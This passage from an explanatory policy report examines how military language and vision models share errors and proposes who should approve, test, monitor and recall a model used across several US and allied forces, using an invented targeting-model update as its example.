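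A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and found a smaller benefit. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the share was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request. A force that seeks a second opinion by running the same model again with different instructions therefore gains fairly little.

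### How often language models share a wrong answer

Many military uses of language models involve judgements rather than programs, so it also matters whether different models give the same wrong answers to questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both got it wrong (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). A simple baseline is the rate expected if both models guessed at random among the wrong options.

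| Question set | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, from Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Using models from different companies reduced shared errors only a little. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed on errors more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on the Stanford set and 7 points on the other. Some apparently unrelated models made nearly identical errors. One from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer in more than 99% of the cases where both erred, although neither company has published any connection between them.

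More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel and colleagues found the same in 2025 using a different measure. If a buyer uses the two most accurate models to check each other, they may therefore be more likely than any other pair to miss the same errors. Part of the effect might come from mistakes in the tests' answer keys, since good models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong.

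Shared errors also make one model a poor judge of another. When Kim and colleagues used a model to mark the others' answers, it scored weaker models too highly because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. An officer who had asked a second company's chatbot about the Chinese ship's cargo might have received the same false answer and taken it as confirmation.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found similar results on another subject. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

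Forecasting is closer to intelligence work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Shared outcomes can raise this correlation, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for all three models. For example, three forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

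### The dispute over the baseline

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a more general objection to how researchers measure monoculture, the reliance of many users on the same or very similar models. Researchers usually measure it by how much more the models agree than some baseline predicts. Random guessing is a weak baseline because some questions are hard for all models and some wrong answers are plausible. Nikhil Garg also worked on the 2025 study.

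A reanalysis of the same two sets of questions used a method from exam design that estimates how hard each question is and how able each model is. The method treats any agreement that difficulty and ability can explain as expected. Most of the excess agreement shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

Their second experiment makes that result harder to interpret. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models hardly seemed related. The similarity among them appeared as models from other companies were added. This happens because the method learns which questions are hard from the models themselves, so if every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the questions it affects just look difficult. Jo and colleagues can't say which explanation is right for the Stanford data, and they prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

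A stricter comparison still found some shared failure. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten groups of tests, using a baseline that accounts for tempting wrong answers to each question. They estimated how different two models are by measuring how well a compression program could shorten their combined writing. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and about half that, 0.086, for the most different. Some of the remaining shared failure could be due to questions that are hard for many models, because the baseline assumes that a model is equally likely to err on every question.

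The dispute matters because the remedy depends on why both models miss a mine. If half-buried mines are hard to see on any sonar image, another sonar model won't help much, and the navy needs a different sensor. The navy needs new recordings if the models miss a mine because their training data didn't include that kind of mine.

A second supplier does not make up for missing data if it trains on the same recordings as the first. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) show why in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, using a rare group that may be missing from a shared data set. Suppose one mine in 1,000 is of an unusual type. A random collection of 1,000 mine recordings has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of containing none of that type. If it has none, every model trained on it lacks evidence about that type, however many companies build the models. With 5,000 recordings the chance falls to 0.7%, so a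 navy may gain more from extra recordings than from an extra supplier.

### When a better shared algorithm leaves everyone worse off

Sharing a model can do harm even when it is more accurate than the alternatives and nothing unusual happens. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved this in 2021 for firms that choose from the same pool of applicants. Cohen and colleagues, including Kleinberg, summarise the result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still give a worse overall outcome than noisier, independent evaluators.

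A small example with invented numbers shows how. Two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, one of whom is outstanding. Each firm's own recruiter ranks her first 50% of the time, second 30% and third 20%. An algorithm available to both firms does better, ranking her first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

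If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires her whenever the algorithm ranks her first or second, which is 80% of the time. If both use their own recruiters, the first firm hires her 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's recruiter independently compares her with one other applicant and prefers her 65% of the time. One of the two firms therefore hires her 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 82.5% of the time. The recruiters are less accurate individually but do better together because the second can correct the first one's mistake.

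Neither firm has a reason to keep its recruiter, however. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

| | It uses its own recruiter | It uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The rival uses a recruiter | 41.25% | 47.5% |
| The rival uses the algorithm | 38% | 40% |

Whatever the rival does, the algorithm is the better choice. Both firms therefore adopt it, and each ends up with 40% instead of 41.25%.

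The result is that a better algorithm can make its users worse off, although a sufficiently accurate one would still leave them better off. This assumes that the firms compete for the same people, an applicant can take only one job, each firm acts in its own interest, and the recruiters' errors are independent. The last assumption fails if the firms replace their recruiters with different language models. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been random and independent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so this comparison also has the baseline problem.

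Unlike a group of competing firms, a military force has a commander who can order some units to use a different model, even if it is slightly worse for each of them. Convergence is more likely among the army, navy and air force, which could all end up with the same model if each buys the best one for its own needs.

Drones also don't compete for mines. If 100 drones search 100 separate strips of seabed, the most accurate model finds the most mines on average, and sharing it mainly affects how the misses cluster, as in the earlier calculation with 100 platforms. Using different models raises the average only where more than one of them checks the same thing. Suppose two drones search each strip with different models that each miss 2% of the mines, and a tenth of those misses have a shared cause. Together they miss about 0.23% of the mines. If both drones instead used a single model that misses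 only 1%, and they recorded similar images, together they could still miss nearly 1%.

The firms also face no enemy. An enemy who discovers a type of mine that a force's models miss will lay more of them, and a failure rate measured on last year's mines will then be too low.

### What a buyer would have to measure

A second model can replace the first when the first is unavailable, or check its output for errors. Shared mistakes hardly matter for a replacement. The buyer mainly needs separate hosting and workflows already tested on the second model.

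When one model checks another, the most useful number is how often the second fails on cases where the first has failed. Ghanem proposes a ratio of this kind for AI systems that write and test software. For mine detection, the ratio is the second model's miss rate on the mines the first model missed, divided by its miss rate on all mines. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent. In the two-check example with a shared cause, the second model misses about 11% of the mines the first missed and 1% of all mines, so the ratio is about 11.

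Measuring whether two models fail independently takes a lot of data. If the first model misses 1% of mines, the navy needs recordings of about 10,000 known mines to collect 100 misses. The second model should miss about one of those 100 if the failures are independent and about eleven in the shared-cause example, a difference that is easy to see. But if the second model missed none of them, the navy could conclude with 95% confidence only that both models miss the same mine less than 0.03% of the time, and that limit is still three times the 0.01% expected under independence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail.

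The choice of test cases matters as much as their number. The navy should report the joint miss rate separately for each kind of seabed and each type of mine. It should also build decoys that fool the first model and count how many also fool the second, because an enemy would do the same. Disagreements about baselines don't affect these figures, since the navy needs the whole joint miss rate, not just the part that counts as monoculture.

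Buying models from different companies is weak evidence that they will fail independently. Ghanem points out that suppliers often train on overlapping public data, and that two products may be adapted from the same base model. A buyer should ask what each model was built from and which recordings it was trained on. A check that works on another principle, such as a magnetic sensor or a fixed rule, is less likely to share a language or image model's blind spots, though it will have its own.

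The buyer must also decide what happens when the two models disagree. The joint miss rate applies only if the navy treats an object as a mine when either model flags it. If each model wrongly flags 5% of rocks, and they rarely flag the same ones, divers will have to inspect nearly 10% of the rocks. Knight and Leveson describe how civilian systems of the 1980s dealt with disagreement between two programs. The Airbus A310's flap control disconnected itself, and Swedish railway signals turned red. A minehunter can likewise stop and look again, but a ship with a missile coming towards it cannot safely pause, so its crew needs to know beforehand which model to follow.

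These measurements no longer apply once either supplier changes its model. An update may remove a shared blind spot or create one, for instance if both companies start training on the same new recordings. The navy would therefore have to run the comparison again before each release. It would also have to keep its test cases secret from both suppliers, because otherwise both models could learn to pass the same test.

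## Who approves, tests and can stop a model used across a force

A new version of a model needs to be tested before anyone decides whether it is good enough to use. In the US military, several officials share that decision because each weapon and each computer network has its own approvals. An invented example shows how they would handle one update to a shared model.

Suppose the Navy, the Air Force and a regional headquarters use the same model to label vessels in camera images. It runs on 60 armed uncrewed boats, 20 unarmed surveillance drones, and a headquarters server that suggests targets to staff officers. An enemy has started disguising attack craft as fishing boats, so the supplier retrains the model to spot them. The new version, version 8, finds most of the disguised craft but also mistakes some real fishing boats for attack craft, which nobody has noticed yet.

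### Permission to run on a network

Before software can run on a military network, an official has to sign an authorisation to operate, accepting the remaining security risk. Gabriele Chiulli, who wrote the memo about the NGC2 prototype, was that official for the Army's system. An older CSIS paper, *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs*, says this is awkward for AI because models need constant retraining and redeployment, but a programme manager has to get the system approved for every network involved in building and using it.

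Version 8 would therefore fall under up to three authorising officials. One may have signed a continuous authorisation, which approves the supplier's method of producing updates, so later versions need no new signature. Another may want to examine the change first, so the drones might get version 8 two months before the boats.

These officials would be unlikely to catch the problem with the fishing boats, because they check whether an intruder could alter the file or use it to reach the rest of the network. A file can be secure and still contain a bad model.

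The rules on AI security are expanding. The defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a department-wide policy on threats such as tampering with models. It also requires a team to develop a common framework for assessing models. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gives defence and intelligence leaders 120 days to draw up basic AI security practices and standard test methods. A standard test that included fishing boats would help all three users of version 8, although the agencies may classify some of the methods.

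A Pentagon software instruction that took effect on 8 September requires teams to record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That rule covers AI used as a programming tool. With the same kind of record for version 8, investigators could see which images were used to train it to recognise fishing boats.

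### Approval as a weapon

The main rule for armed systems with some autonomy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its best-known requirement, quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Gallego (2026), a letter from an Arizona senator to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the directive also aims to ensure that weapons work as intended and only within a defined area, can be stopped by people, and withstand an enemy's attempts to manipulate them.

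Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action. Many such weapons need senior review twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before development starts. The same officials review it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the directive includes a full-page flowchart to help officials work out what applies to them and sets up a working group to oversee the process.

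The same error in version 8 would receive very different scrutiny depending on where the model ran. The boats probably need the senior review if they choose their own targets, but normally don't if a sailor selects each one. The drones carry no weapons and the headquarters server only makes suggestions, so neither would normally need the review, although a false label on the server could end up on a target list that many units use.

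CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this boundary is out of date and proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The headquarters server would then get a review like the one the boats get. Deciding where to stop would be difficult, since maps and databases also contribute to targeting. The old database that wrongly listed the school in Minab would count too, and three senior officials could not personally review every such tool.

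The boundary will matter more if headquarters software starts to act by itself. A targeting doctrine the military approved in April 2026 envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true because the quoted passage describes future systems. The doctrine also calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not provide them.

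Directive 3000.09 calls for more testing when a software change, including one caused by machine learning, alters how a weapon operates after its first operational tests. This testing is meant to make sure the weapon's safety features still work. It is harder to tell when an update is big enough to need the senior officials' approval again. Version 8 adds a kind of target that the boats previously ignored, which is a strong reason to ask for it.

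Trump's memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommended tighter definitions instead of a complete rewrite. In early December the January 2023 version was still the latest publicly known, though the Pentagon may have issued another without publishing it. Gallego fears that a hasty update could weaken the safeguards and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He adds that an adversary might deliberately trigger such an incident so that a host country would restrict American bases.

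### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews since 1974. Directive 3000.09 also requires a legal review, which the deputy secretary cannot waive.

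Article 36 does not specify when new software makes an old weapon "new". In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommends a new review when a modification alters the weapon's function. By that standard, a new colour scheme on the operator's screen would not need a review, but version 8 would, because the boats might fire on vessels that they would have left alone under version 7.

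The lawyers would need test results broken down by place. Suppose version 8 recognises 90% of the disguised attack craft and wrongly flags 2% of fishing boats. In a bay with five attack craft and 500 fishing boats, it will flag an average of 4.5 attack craft and ten fishing boats, so about 69% of the boats it flags will be civilian. Farther out, with five attack craft and 50 fishing boats, it will flag an average of 4.5 attack craft and one fishing boat, so the civilian share will be about 18%.

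A lawyer might therefore accept version 8 on the drones, whose operators look at each flagged boat, but refuse to let armed boats in the bay fire based on labels from the same model file. The harm a model can do depends on what it controls and where, which is a good reason to approve systems one at a time.

### Operational testing after the cuts

In an operational test, ordinary users operate a system under realistic conditions. The services run these tests, while the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, approves test plans and reports on the programmes it oversees. Outsiders know so much about the F-35's software faults because of DOT&E's reports.

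The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, is now much smaller. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports GAO's findings from June 2026. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and the office's contractor support ended within a week. Staffing had recovered to 45 by September. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. It was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in a fast-track scheme for new weapons.

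Hegseth's memo promised savings of $300 million a year and a more efficient force. The cuts also spared some work that matters for shared software, since new units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office. But DOT&E lost two directorates, one for networked systems, space and missile defence and another that handled emerging technologies. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented weaknesses, though it did not identify any that had.

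A shared model could also miss independent testing because DOT&E lists programmes rather than models. The list might include the boats but not the drones. Version 8 would be a small change within each programme and might not seem worth an independent test to anyone, even though it would affect 80 vehicles and a headquarters in total.

A new command may take over some of the testing. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In October, only the Senate's version included the provision. Such a command could test one model on many vehicles and notice patterns that separate programmes would miss. But it would also be judging equipment it had pushed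 into service, a conflict of interest that an independent office avoids.

Hegseth is planning a similar body, Autonomous Warfare Command. The officials setting it up want the Pentagon to choose which systems to buy in quantity based on competitions, exercises and combat performance, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is the most realistic test, but people may be killed before the results reveal a fault like version 8's.

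### Several approvals for one file

The table shows the likely checks on version 8, assuming that its users follow the ordinary rules.

| | Armed boats | Surveillance drones | Headquarters server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security authorisation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | If they choose their own targets | No | No |
| Legal review as a weapon | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
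| Likely decision to install | Navy programme office | Air Force programme office | Headquarters or its software office |

The table has no column for the model as a whole. Each official can approve or refuse version 8 for one system, but none of the rules described here makes anyone responsible for deciding whether all three should get it. A Navy officer who considers the risk acceptable on boats has no reason to think about the headquarters server. Nor would anyone necessarily ask what happens if all three systems make the same mistake at once. For example, the drones could report a fishing boat as an attack craft, the headquarters server could confirm the report, and a boat could go to intercept it.

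Sharing is nevertheless official policy. Trump's memorandum orders the defence and intelligence agencies to start exchanging data and models across their networks, and to make AI available for several missions where possible. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 also supports sharing and calls for "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The strategy aims to make the latest commercial models available within 30 days of public release, and it requires officials to justify refusing a data request from the Pentagon's AI office.

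In 2025, GAO found that nobody was clearly in charge of dealing with obstacles to sharing. Leaders of the effort to connect the services told GAO that problems such as excessive secrecy were outside their responsibility, and other officials knew of no one working on them. The services also knew little about what others had learned in experiments. If the Navy discovered version 8's fault in an exercise, the Air Force might not learn of it until it found the same fault itself. The Pentagon accepted two of GAO's three recommendations in full and one in part.

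Reciprocity, in which one office accepts another's results, can speed up repeated approvals, but it reduces the chance that someone will notice a fault. Suppose ten systems use a model, and each system's reviewers have an independent 30% chance of noticing a fault. The chance that at least one group notices it is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. If nine of the groups accept the first group's result instead of doing their own review, the chance is 30%.

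This example overstates the benefit of separate reviews. If all ten groups read the same test report from the supplier, they will probably miss the same things, and a group that finds a fault helps the others only if it tells them. Ten full reviews also take ten times as much work as one. A sensible compromise would be to share results about the model file, such as security scans and benchmark scores, and repeat the tests that depend on the platform, such as checking how a boat reacts when the model gives it a wrong label.

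Autonomous Warfare Command could eventually coordinate releases for uncrewed systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants the command to reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027 and plans to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of 2026. Even if the command gains strong powers over uncrewed systems, it might have no authority over the headquarters server. The command's planners also want commanders in the Pacific and Europe to choose different mixtures of equipment, which would reduce how far one bad update can spread.

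### The argument that delay is also a risk

Hegseth argues that approval should be faster because delays also get soldiers killed. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, according to Defense News. When he announced the new command in September 2026, he argued that war was changing faster than "the process to support it", The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

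He is right that refusing an update has consequences. Disguised attack craft can approach the boats until they receive version 8. An official who refuses the update usually hears about the accident it might have caused, but seldom about the attack it would have prevented.

Hegseth has turned this argument into rules for one class of equipment, counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo he signed on 28 September. Under the memo, lawyers should complete weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. When tests show a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant temporary or conditional approval while others finish the paperwork.

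Conditional approval would suit version 8. The Navy could allow it for a month on boats far from fishing grounds and collect results. The rule on repeat reviews is harder to apply to models, because the size of the change in a retrained model's weights is a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed. Someone has to test the model to find out whether the change was material, so the rule can't be used to skip that test.

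The memo also makes refusing harder than approving. A corrected version dated 5 November tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Published accounts mention no matching record for an approval that goes badly. An official who is unsure about a system therefore has an incentive to approve it and avoid the paperwork. Recording approvals as well as delays and denials, along with what happened afterwards, would show over time whether the Pentagon was approving systems too slowly or too quickly.

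### Monitoring and withdrawal

If version 8 is released with its fault, the next chance to catch it is during use. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The Pentagon's 2021 guidance encourages monitoring, but it is a memo, not a binding instruction.

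The office that promotes that guidance is understaffed. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten posts as of February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. A council of the department's AI officials did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The council would be well suited to letting the Navy warn the Air Force about version 8, but GAO found that it still had no charter setting out what it does or how often it meets.

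Suppose a Navy operator notices that a boat has labelled a trawler as an attack craft. The operator can stop that boat, and the commander can order all 60 to stop using the model for targeting. The Navy's programme office can return the boats to version 7. An authorising official can withdraw permission for the model to run on his own network. None of these steps removes version 8 from the drones or the headquarters, which may keep sending the boats false targets.

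The supplier may be the only party with a list of everyone who has version 8, but it can't withdraw that version by itself. Trump's memorandum requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that forces depend on, or materially change it, without the government's knowledge and approval. The reasons are obvious after the dispute with Anthropic. But a supplier that discovers the fault outside working hours needs to be able to reach someone who can act for all three users.

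The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing, fixing and recovering from failures and attacks, but never uses the term again in its published text. Its classified annex or other rules may assign these duties. A workable arrangement would let any user raise an alarm and give one named official the authority to suspend the model everywhere and a deadline for deciding whether to do so.

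Suspending version 8 on every platform would leave the force with version 7, which cannot recognise the disguised craft. The official would therefore need to be able to withdraw version 8 from the boats but keep it on the drones, where a person checks each label.

### Britain, NATO and the international talks

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, a defence ministry directive on dependable AI from November 2024. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. The Royal Navy and the Royal Air Force therefore each have their own officer, and the two would still have to agree on who could recall a model that both services used.

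NATO adopted six principles for AI in 2021, covering lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias. Governability is the most relevant because it includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. None of the six deals with a model that several allies share. If Norwegian and British boats both ran the same model, each government could switch off its own copies, but the principles would not require either to tell the other why.

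The UN talks on autonomous weapons are held under a treaty on conventional weapons and require consensus. In 2019 the treaty's members adopted eleven guiding principles. Under these, people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, new weapons should undergo legal review, and states should consider safeguards against hacking and false data. All of this would apply to the armed boats. But the principles do not mention one model serving many weapons, and a headquarters tool that only advises a commander barely falls within a discussion about autonomous weapons, if at all.

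The REAIM summits on responsible military AI cover a wider range of uses, including decision support, but produce only non-binding political declarations. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only about 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. The declaration supports human responsibility, clear chains of command and thorough testing. These are useful for any military AI, but they don't determine who may release or recall a shared model.

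Article 36 requires each state that has joined the protocol to do its own legal review, and allies using the same model can reach different conclusions because they have joined different treaties. Britain might approve version 8 only for boats with a human operator, while another ally approves it without that condition. If the supplier then sends both countries version 9, each has to decide again, perhaps without access to the classified images the other relies on.

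### Who is responsible when version 8 kills someone

Suppose a boat running version 8 attacks a trawler and kills its crew. The operator saw the label "attack craft" with a score of 94% and had eight seconds to object. The commander had approved the patrol after reading a favourable test report. An allied navy had provided training images, some with fishing boats wrongly labelled. The supplier had trained the model on those images and tested it against a benchmark with few fishing boats.

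Under international law, a state is responsible for unlawful acts by its armed forces, so the victims' families may have a claim whichever of these people made the worst mistake. The state's responsibility does not determine who should have prevented the attack. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though recklessness is enough in some legal systems. Perhaps none of the four acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness, because each did a limited job in a fairly ordinary way.

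American law also gives suppliers some protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that the contractor knew about and the government didn't. The last condition gives a supplier a reason to report weaknesses. It is less clear what would count as a precise specification for a trained model, since a contract can require 90% accuracy without anyone specifying how the model reaches its answers.

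Blaming the operator could be unfair, even though he was the last person who could have stopped the attack. Eight seconds may be too short to identify a trawler, and he knew nothing about the training images. Making the commander responsible for everything has a similar weakness, because a commander can refuse to use the model near fishing grounds only if the test report describes the problem.

Responsibility works better if each party answers for what it controls. The allied navy should answer for the accuracy of its labels and for reporting errors it finds later. The supplier should answer for its tests and for disclosing what they left out. The commander should answer for keeping the boats within the conditions that testers approved, and the operator for stopping an attack when something looks wrong and there is time to act. Investigators can assign responsibility this way only if they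 know which version of the model was running, what it was trained on and who approved it.

It still does not cover the decision to send version 8 to everyone, which none of the four controlled. Representative Don Bacon told a hearing in 2025 that the Pentagon often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to Military Times. A single release official would fix that for a shared model. The official would sign for each version, keep a list of its users and have the power to recall it. The Navy, the Air Force and the headquarters could still refuse a version for their own systems, so one person's bad judgement could not force it on all of them.

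The official would have authority only over their own country's forces. An American could not order Norway to stop using version 8 on its boats, so allies who share a model would have to agree beforehand on how quickly they must warn one another of a fault and what they must disclose about it.
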